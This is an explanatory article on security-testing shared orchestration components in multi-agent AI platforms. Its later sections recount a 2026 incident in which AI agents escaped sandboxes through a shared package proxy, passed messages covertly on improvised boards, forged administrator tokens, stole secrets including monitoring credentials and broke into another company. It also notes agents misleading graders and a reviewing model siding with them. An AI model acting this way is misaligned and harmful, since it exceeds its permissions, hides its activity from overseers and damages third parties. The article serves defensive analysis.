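# Red-teaming the orchestration plane of multi-agent AI platforms

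## What is the orchestration plane of a multi-agent platform?

A multi-agent AI platform is a software system that runs many AI agents at once, often for several customers. Its orchestration plane is the set of shared components that assign work to those agents, carry their messages, give them credentials and run their code. Red-teaming the orchestration plane means attacking these components, with the owner's permission, to learn what a real fault or intruder could reach through them.

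An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) with tools attached, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code interpreter. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model picks an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. The agent needs permission to do these things on somebody's behalf, and most of the security problems come from that permission.

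Using several agents helps with long jobs because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a single agent tends to work one step at a time. Several agents have separate context windows and can search in parallel. When Anthropic tried to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent failed after slow sequential searches, but a lead agent that split the list among subagents succeeded. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team of agents beat the single agent by 90.2%. The developer ran this test itself, on 2025 models, and part of the gain came from spending more money. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary chats.

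Anthropic also thought in 2025 that most coding offered too little parallel work to suit such teams. By May 2026, sixteen Claude agents had built a C compiler together, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). The paper also cites a claim by the Chinese company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 coordinates up to 300 sub-agents, though nobody outside Moonshot had reproduced this. Some platforms are far larger. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published that September.

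### One task, from request to result

The running example is an imaginary platform with 200 agents and ten tenants. A tenant is a customer or team whose agents and data share the platform with those of others, and each tenant here has twenty agents. All 200 agents depend on one orchestrator, one message bus, one credential service, one pool of sandboxes and one package proxy.

One tenant is a furniture maker. A buyer there asks which timber suppliers have raised prices more than their contracts allow.

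The request goes first to the orchestrator, the program or model that decides which agent acts next, on what task and with which tools. Zhang breaks the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give a job to, how the agents should communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. For the buyer's question, the orchestrator starts one agent to read the contracts in the furniture maker's file store, another to collect current prices from the suppliers' websites, and a third to do the sums.

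How much the orchestrator decides varies from system to system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes systems that call agents in a fixed rotation, systems in which a central orchestrator picks the next agent at each step from the reports so far, and a more elaborate version of the second kind that keeps a written ledger of the task. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory before doing anything else, so that the plan isn't lost when the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.

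The message bus is the shared channel or queue that carries assignments from the orchestrator to the agents and results back. On some platforms it is separate software, while on others it is just the code that returns a subagent's answer to the lead agent, like any other tool result. Common protocols for this traffic include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP, November 2024), which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A, April 2025), which connects agents to each other. The format of the messages is less settled. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) leaves open whether agents should write to each other in free prose or fill in structured fields for the task, the evidence and the constraints.

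The agent reading the contracts has to log in to the file store, so it uses the credential service, which stores or issues the keys and tokens that agents need to reach other systems. Platforms differ in how far they separate agents from these credentials. In the design that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the agent never holds the keys to outside services. It sends a request and a session token to a proxy, which fetches the matching credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic had first run everything in one container, with the credentials next to the code that the agent wrote. It moved away from that partly for reliability and partly because an attacker could get the credentials just by persuading the model to read its own environment. *Agyn* (2026) reports that kagent, an open-source platform, puts the keys for its models into environment variables where the agent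 runs, though *Agyn* presents a competing platform, so its comparisons deserve some caution. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) finds that common orchestration platforms keep the credential store and the workflow runtime in a single trust domain.

The third agent writes a short script to compare the prices and runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep an agent's code from the host machine, the network and other agents. The script needs a spreadsheet library. The sandbox has no direct internet access, so it requests the library from the package proxy, an internal service that fetches software packages for such machines. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes a research environment of this kind, in which each run had its own container and internal mirrors replaced the public package registries. For some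 workloads, agents could also read internet pages through a web cache under central rules. This setup was meant to let agents install what they needed while keeping outbound traffic limited and visible.

The platform keeps a log throughout the run. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct the whole run. In Anthropic's design, if the control loop crashes, it restarts from the last recorded event. Someone able to alter the log could therefore hide what an agent did and also change what it does next. Finally, the orchestrator collects the results and sends the buyer a list of suppliers.

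### An agent's permissions and the platform's

At each step above, a component with very broad permissions did a narrow task for one agent. On the example platform, the two sets of permissions look like this.

| Component | What one agent may ask of it | What the component itself can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Take a subtask and report on it | Start, stop and redirect all 200 agents, and choose their tools |
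| Message bus | Send and read its own tenant's messages | Read, deliver or withhold every message |
| Credential service | Use the accounts that its task requires | Use or issue credentials for all ten tenants |
| Sandbox pool | Run code in its own sandbox | Create and destroy every sandbox and set its network access |
| Package proxy | Fetch a software package | Reach the internet and supply packages to every sandbox |

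The access listed in the right-hand column is legitimate, since a credential service must be able to open all ten tenants' file stores to serve them. But the furniture maker's agents stay out of a competitor's files only because the service correctly checks which tenant a request comes from. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a control layer that approves or refuses agents' actions. It requires every tenant to have its own policies, identities and state, and no decision about one tenant may depend on anything belonging to another. This design requirement is demanding because a single logically central authority makes the decisions for every tenant, so the separation between them is a rule inside a shared program. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places validation, monitoring and recovery in the orchestration layer too, so an intruder who controls that layer may also control the safeguards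 meant to detect the intrusion.

### Data and metadata

Triedman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that travel between agents. Data is the content that agents produce, such as the table of timber prices. Metadata is the information that steers the system, such as plans, status reports, progress updates and error messages. If the web agent returns a wrong price, the buyer gets a wrong answer. False metadata can change what the platform does even when all the data is correct. For example, if the web agent falsely reports that a supplier's page will not open without some further step, the orchestrator may assign another agent to take that step.

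Missing metadata also causes trouble when there is no attacker. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* lists a failure in which a worker stops without sending a status report and the orchestrator assumes it is still making progress. The remedy is regular signals that a worker is still running and explicit acknowledgements of each job. These signals show that a report arrived, but not whether it is true. When agents write to each other in free prose, a single paragraph can contain a supplier's price, an error message and a suggestion about what to do next.

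### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve them for interview, and the system obeys it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may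 never exist. Developers try to detect attacks, mark passages as data, and train models to give instructions priority over data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. The agency suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

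The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident at Tymshare, a company whose customers were effectively tenants on its shared computers. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same place. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

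Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was wrong when it was written. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Refusing to write debugging output in the compiler's home directory could block users with a legitimate reason to put output there. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a list of them all would need constant upkeep. Tymshare did add a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer could then pass on only references he already held, and he held none to the billing file.

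An agent that reads a stranger's web page while holding its user's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler in the original example of a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Triedman and colleagues apply the term to sub-agents, which take in the stranger's request as untrusted text and pass it on in a report that the orchestrator trusts. If the orchestrator acts on that report, it carries out the request with the platform's authority.

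The Record reports the NCSC's warning that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not work on language models. That seems right about the model but too pessimistic about the systems around it. A credential service is ordinary software and can tie each request to one session and one tenant, as Anthropic's proxy does, so the agent never holds the key. The proxy still cannot detect whether a request came from the buyer's instructions or from text on a web page.

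### What red-teaming is

In a red-team exercise, authorised testers act as an adversary. They choose a goal that would matter to a real attacker, such as reading the furniture maker's contracts from another tenant's account, and look for any route to it, combining small weaknesses when no single one is enough. Writers use the term loosely. For example, the hardening checklist in *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* lists red-teaming and penetration tests together without distinguishing them.

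A vulnerability scan is narrower than a red-team exercise. It uses an automated tool to compare a system's software and settings with a catalogue of known flaws and list the matches. Scans take little effort and are worth running often, but a scan of Tymshare's compiler would probably have found nothing, since the software did what its programmers had told it to do. The loss came from a combination of permissions, and a red team's job is to find such combinations.

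A model evaluation tests the model while its surroundings are meant to stay fixed, whereas a red team of the orchestration plane tests those surroundings. For example, ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face incident, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off the filters it uses in its products to see the model's full ability. A good result for a model does not carry over to the multi-agent system it runs in. Triedman and colleagues got multi-agent systems to run malicious code even where the individual agents resisted prompt injection.

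### Where an adversary may start

A red team's findings depend heavily on how much access it starts with. The example platform has five starting positions.

- The author of content that agents read. This person has no account and controls only a web page, an email or a file, and has to wait for an agent to open it.
- A tenant. A paying customer, or someone who has taken over a customer's account, can give tasks to twenty agents and see how the platform responds.
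- One compromised agent. The adversary controls what a single agent sends, including its status reports, and can use whatever permissions that agent has.
- A compromised supplier. The adversary has altered something that the platform takes in from outside, such as a software package, a tool or a model.
- An insider. An employee or contractor of the platform's operator can already reach the orchestrator's settings or the credential service.

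Kong and colleagues divide the risks of agent communication into those from compromised agents and those from malicious users and environments. These categories cover the first three positions on the list. The supplier and the insider are familiar from the security of any large computer system. Access roughly increases from the top of the list to the bottom, but danger does not necessarily increase with it. Triedman and colleagues assumed only the first position, with every agent benign, and could still run code of their choice.

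The same damage can occur without an adversary. An agent that meets an obstacle may try to get around it in ways nobody permitted. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve test exercises. Even rare violations add up at scale. CNA reports that Anthropic screens every action on its internal platform before it runs, and that in August 2026 this screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Some of those were presumably false alarms.

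## Why can one compromised component affect many agents?

A compromise can spread from component A to component B if A can change what B does or obtain B's authority. For example, the orchestrator can change what an agent does by giving it a different task, and code in a sandbox can obtain another component's authority if it finds a key there. An engineer can draw this as a directed graph, with a point for each component and an arrow from A to B wherever A can do either. The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows.

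*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent systems, reports a narrower definition. In that definition, the graph shows only permissions, and the radius is every resource that a subject can access. The graph therefore leaves out influence, such as how the web agent's reports affect what the orchestrator does next.

### The graph of the example platform

On the example platform, the orchestrator, the message bus, the sandbox pool and the package proxy each have an arrow to all 200 agents. The bus also has an arrow to the orchestrator. The credential service has arrows to the credentials of all ten tenants, and each credential has an arrow to its tenant's file store. An agent has only a few arrows, to its sandbox and the accounts its task requires. It has an arrow to the orchestrator only if the orchestrator acts on false reports.

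Suppose an attacker controls the agent that reads the furniture maker's contracts. If that agent can only read, and the orchestrator ignores false reports, the attacker gets only the contracts and that one agent. If the attacker also gets a credential for the furniture maker's whole file store, they can plant text that all twenty of its agents will read, but no arrow leads to the other nine tenants. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can reach all 200 agents and everything they may open. The arrow from an agent back to the orchestrator therefore increases the blast radius from one agent to 200.

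*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that the blast radius can only shrink along a chain of delegation, provided that each agent passes on no more than its own permissions and the infrastructure deducts every action from a budget before the action runs. The damage from a compromised sub-agent is therefore limited to that agent's permissions and remaining budget. This guarantee is useful, but it covers authority passed down the chain, not false reports that a sub-agent sends up to an orchestrator with wider permissions.

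### The arithmetic of a shared credential

Suppose that over some period an attacker compromises each of n = 200 agents with probability p = 0.5%, independently of the others. If every agent has its own credential and no compromise spreads, the expected number of affected agents is np = 1.

Now suppose that all the agents share one credential that gives access to all of them, so compromising any one agent exposes the rest. The chance that no agent is compromised is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 63%. The expected number of agents affected is n(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), or about 127.

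Both designs have a 63% chance of an incident, but the shared credential increases its size from an average of 1.6 agents to all 200. When np is small, the expected loss with a shared credential is close to n²p, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the loss, whereas with separate credentials it would only double.

| Design | Expected number of agents affected | Agents lost through one compromise |
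|---|---|---|
| A credential for each agent | 1 | 1 |
| A credential for each tenant's twenty agents | 19 | 20 |
| One credential for all agents | 127 | 200 |
| One credential for all agents, with p halved | 79 | 200 |

Giving each tenant its own credential helps more here than making every agent twice as hard to compromise. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same mathematics to ordinary mistakes. If a single undetected error spoils the result, a team of n agents can fail up to n times as often as one agent.

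The figure of 127 assumes that the attacker always finds the credential, that it works everywhere, and that nobody revokes it in time. Relaxing any of these assumptions lowers the number. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, which is probably the least realistic one.

### Agents that run the same model

If 200 agents run the same model with similar instructions, a poisoned web page that fools one of them will probably fool many others. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them fail together, and otherwise none fail. The expected number affected is still 1, because the average does not depend on whether failures are independent. But the chance of losing all 200 agents rises from about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰, with separate credentials and independent failures, to one in 200.

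In this extreme case, the expected number is 1 whether or not the agents share a credential. When agents are identical, separate credentials no longer protect against total failure. In practice p may also rise, because an attacker who finds text that works on one agent can send it to the rest.

The best measurements of how strongly models' errors correlate come from forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation, 200 such agents would be equivalent to only 1.5. Across different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to 2.2.

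*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, on 568 questions for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. Neither paper measured whether the same attack works on several models, but their results suggest that buying models from several vendors gives less independence than the number of vendors implies.

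### Four routes by which harm spreads

In the calculation above, the compromise spreads through shared authority. Two agents can use the same account, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains access to everything that account can access. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, that damage depends on the authority an attacker can gain through an agent as well as on which agents the attacker can reach. Revoking the account's credential stops the compromise from spreading this way.

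Revoking a credential does not stop an attack that spreads through content several agents read, such as a web page, a plan or a memory. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test system with one planner and two executors. An altered message gives one executor a false role and task, and the second executor then accepts the altered instruction from the first, although no credential is transferred. Yang and colleagues note that the effect can persist after its source is removed, because it survives in memories and in any new agents that inherit them.

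A shared execution host is a machine that runs several agents' sandboxes. If the example platform spreads its 200 sandboxes evenly over ten machines, an attacker who escapes from one sandbox onto the host can reach the other nineteen there. The platform may well place sandboxes wherever there is room, so those nineteen can belong to other tenants. Giving each tenant a separate credential then protects them less than it appears to, since the attacker may be able to read several tenants' credentials on one machine.

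A fault in a shared component can stop many agents even without an attacker. On 12 June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields went into the database of Service Control, the Google Cloud system that checks requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the entry reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that Google's systems then could not authorise programmatic requests to any service. A crash in the example platform's credential service would stop its agents in much the same way, including those whose own software was working. There is much less evidence for deliberate attacks of this kind. Yang and colleagues found only one work with direct evidence, in which blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent.

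### Defences that fail together

Adding defences, the usual remedy for an unreliable one, helps less when they all depend on the same component. If three checks each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, all three miss only one in 1,000. Now suppose all three read their rules from the same file, and the attacker has a 1% chance of being able to change it and so get past them all. The attacker's chance of getting through is now about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fourth check that reads the same file would reduce it only to about 1.01%, because more checks don't reduce the 1% chance that the attacker can change the file.

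Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the simplest way to model it, which assumes that every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs. If a tenth of each agent's 0.5% risk came from such a cause, the chance of losing all 200 agents at once would be one in 2,000. Engineers can often estimate this fraction for pumps and valves from past failures, but a platform's record of accidents may be a poor guide to it because attackers look for the common cause.

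Google released new code one region at a time to guard against bad updates. The faulty code went through this process without trouble because it would run only after a particular kind of policy change. When that change came, it reached all regions almost at once because policy data was not kept separate by region.

Programs written independently don't necessarily fail independently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs, written in three languages by five coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in their failures. There is even less reason to expect independent failures when a platform uses one model to write, review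 and test code.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested two defences separately and together. Their system had a reviewing agent, the Validator, and an Executor that could change a database. When they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, every unsafe action went through without further defences. When they required both a signed token for each action and a separate check against a written policy, no unsafe action went through, although the Validator was still compromised.

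When the attacker also held the signing secret, the tokens alone were no better than no defence, while the policy check alone still stopped everything. The experiment shows that the policy check helped because it relied on neither the Validator's judgement nor the signing secret. However, the comparison was small, with a single run of 60 tasks, and the main policy came from the same labels used to grade the results. A hand-written policy made without those labels worked equally well in the main tests.

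### The case for central components

The policy check is itself a central component, since every action has to pass through it. The main objection to simply removing central components is that one barrier at a point every attacker must pass through can block every attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three routes to a mass compromise that share several necessary conditions, and removing any one of those conditions closes all three. If 200 agents each kept their own keys, rules and logs, the operator would have 200 places to update and no single place to monitor or stop them.

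*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) partially supports this argument with experiments on 260 configurations of agents. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently, but only 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work. These were ordinary mistakes, however, and an attacker who knows about the coordinator will try to get past it.

The results are mixed when requests are hostile. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave harmful tasks to teams of GPT-4o agents. Of two teams built with the LangGraph framework, the centralised one fully completed 19% of the tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark, against 28% for the decentralised one. On RedCode, which involves running harmful code, the centralised team did worse, at 53% against 25%. Some orchestrators passed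 on only small steps, such as clicking a button, so the receiving agents could not see the harmful purpose. The label "centralised" seems to predict rather little about safety. None of these tests gave the attacker control of the orchestrator.

Suppose each of n agents has probability p of being compromised when the agents use separate credentials. A central credential service would prevent a fraction d of these compromises, but it has its own probability q of being compromised, which would give the attacker control of all n agents. The expected number of compromised agents with the service is qn + (1 − q)n(1 − d)p. This is lower than np, the expected number without it, when q is below roughly dp. If p is 0.5% and the service prevents nine compromises in ten, q must be below about 0.45%. The number of agents cancels out, so in this example the service is worth having on average if it is slightly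 harder to compromise than one ordinary agent.

A small program that reads no untrusted text should be able to meet that standard. An orchestrator that is a language model may not, because it reads reports from all 200 agents and each compromised agent is another chance to corrupt it. Even if it stopped nine compromises in ten, and only one in ten of the remaining compromised agents could steer it, q would be about 1%.

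Expected loss also doesn't show the worst case. When q is 0.1%, the expected loss falls from 1 agent to 0.3, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every agent. An operator whose tenants are hospitals might reasonably accept the higher expected loss to avoid that risk.

The operator can often avoid this choice by centralising the checks but not the credentials. A policy service that can refuse actions but holds no credentials gives an intruder very little access. If it starts approving everything, each agent still has only its own permissions, and the expected loss returns to 1. However, agents cannot act while the service is down. After the June 2025 outage, Google planned to isolate Service Control's checks and make them "fail open", so that requests would still go through when a check failed, according to the copy of its report published by Ventrata, a customer. Failing open is sensible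 for a usage quota, but if the check that keeps the furniture maker's agents out of a competitor's files fails, it would be better to stop work until the check is running again.

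## What did the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about shared services?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment used a shared package proxy to exchange messages and reach the internet. Hundreds of them then broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No person directed the attack, which grew out of the agents' attempts to pass a test. The incident is the best-documented failure of an orchestration plane so far, because both companies published technical accounts and outside researchers examined more than a thousand of the agents' logs.

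### One proxy and one credential for many sandboxes

OpenAI's package proxy was a self-hosted instance of JFrog's Artifactory. It downloaded packages from the internet for the separate sandboxes and kept copies for later requests. OpenAI reports that, by design, many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

OpenAI meant Artifactory only to supply packages to the agents, but it also stored files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) points out that Artifactory does not keep different users' activity separate. An agent could therefore see which packages other agents were installing. In the graph from the previous section, arrows ran in both directions between Artifactory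 and every sandbox, and another ran from Artifactory to the internet.

### Notes left in the proxy

On 8 May, an agent was given a training task that required filling in a spreadsheet from Google Drive links it could not open. The agent attacked Artifactory to get internet access. The attack failed, but the agent accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started to leave their own, and the notes gradually became a message board.

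The agents did this without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential allowed them to write files and to read files that others had written. A vulnerability scan would probably have found nothing wrong, as it would have with Tymshare's compiler. Any storage that two agents can both read and write can serve as a message bus, but OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate containers could not communicate.

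OpenAI thinks the behaviour came from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

### The proxy as a route to the internet

By 26 May, agents could reach the internet through Artifactory. They used server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf, and learned some of what they needed to know from the message board. This was another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the sandbox had no permission to contact outside websites, but the proxy did and acted on the sandbox's request. The sandboxes still had no direct internet access, as OpenAI's rule required.

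On the same day, agents in a workload that could use the central web cache found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in. But the agents had sent data out through the web cache, which was meant for fetching web pages, so the cache had much the same weakness as the package proxy.

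### From package reader to administrator

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test became administrators of Artifactory. An old function for renewing tokens accepted a forged one, which let agents use the shared credential to obtain an administrator's. The agents created a permanent account and installed plugins that could run commands inside the proxy.

The shared credential meant that any agent in many different workloads could have used this flaw, and without it the agents would have had to find another way. The calculation in the previous section assumed that an attacker needs only one success among 200 agents when they share a credential. In this incident, the agents also posted working techniques and credentials on the board, so the others could learn how a successful agent had done it.

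### A warning, an outage and a rebuild

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for services that will accept a connection. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In its table of events, OpenAI dates the first confirmed use of the agents' plugins to 29 June, so stopping the run on the 27th might have prevented the agents from running their own code inside the proxy.

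Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. An alert on 5 July led responders to the unauthorised account and the plugins. OpenAI took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy went into use early on 6 July, and the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the faulty token function, limited the kinds of request that agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog.

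Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. This time they wrote messages in the names of folders, which they could create without logging in.

The repair had closed one route to administrator rights, but agents could still use Artifactory in the two ways they had since May. Every sandbox could leave text there for others to read, and Artifactory could be induced to fetch things from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know how important the board was, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May.

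Wijk and colleagues found that, after the rebuild, agents had started a message board in a different part of Artifactory about five hours before the main July board. The agents later found several more places to leave messages, so closing any one place would have achieved very little.

### Hugging Face's shared workers

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. Agents then took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public, and used it as an outside base. Modal says its platform's isolation held. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

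Hugging Face had a similar problem with a shared service, the pool of workers that processes datasets uploaded by users. These workers opened files from strangers while holding credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Early on 11 July, a malicious dataset caused a worker to return its own settings, including some of those credentials. That afternoon, a second flaw let agents run commands on a worker.

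In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, groups of machines that an operator manages together. They ran code on 41 workers in all. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They opened a draft change in one repository, but nobody merged it.

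The harm to customers was small by comparison. Hugging Face says the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym (summary of the technical timeline, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Of these, 7,677 were on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute (daily counts from noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*).

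Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). One of its repairs was to make sure that a serious alert pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. Because 11 July was a Saturday, this suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on their own machines.

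Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. The damage might have been considerably worse if those agents had kept running.

On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

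### OpenAI's own cluster

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but they show more clearly than the break-in does how a shared store can spread a compromise.

Artifactory kept copies of container images, the software bundles from which new containers start. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw in how it matched names to contents and got it to store their own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. The agent responsible was trying to make the container it was supposed to attack start from the false image, so that it could complete its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any workload had used the false image. But the cache would have supplied it to any workload that requested the trusted image by name, so the damage could have been much greater.

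On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code in the rebuilt Artifactory and steal its signing key. Artifactory accepted any token signed with this key, so the agents could now make administrator tokens at any time.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found the stored key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They decrypted the key, made a new token and again gained administrator access. Shutting down every agent from the earlier attack would not have stopped them, because the compromise was now in the stored files. Yang and colleagues describe the same kind of persistence in agents' memories.

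The agents then used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of an underlying machine, and became administrators of the cluster. They also read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Defences can fail together in these conditions, because an intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring detected this attack at 12:03 that day. The agents read the secrets at about 14:43 and took control of the machine at about 16:00. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

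### What the outside review found

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and almost immediately faced pressure to say more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing resources to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood review appeared on 26 August.

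Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board after 8 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it. About 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

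The board came to have something like its own orchestrator. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents split these into smaller jobs and passed them on. Some agents took on experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others. The reviewers think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

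The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the main board. To check whether transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore probably about right for that board in that week.

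Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. The reviewers caught it making mistakes and siding with the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Some of those agents also tried to mislead the test's automated graders, so parts of some transcripts may be false.

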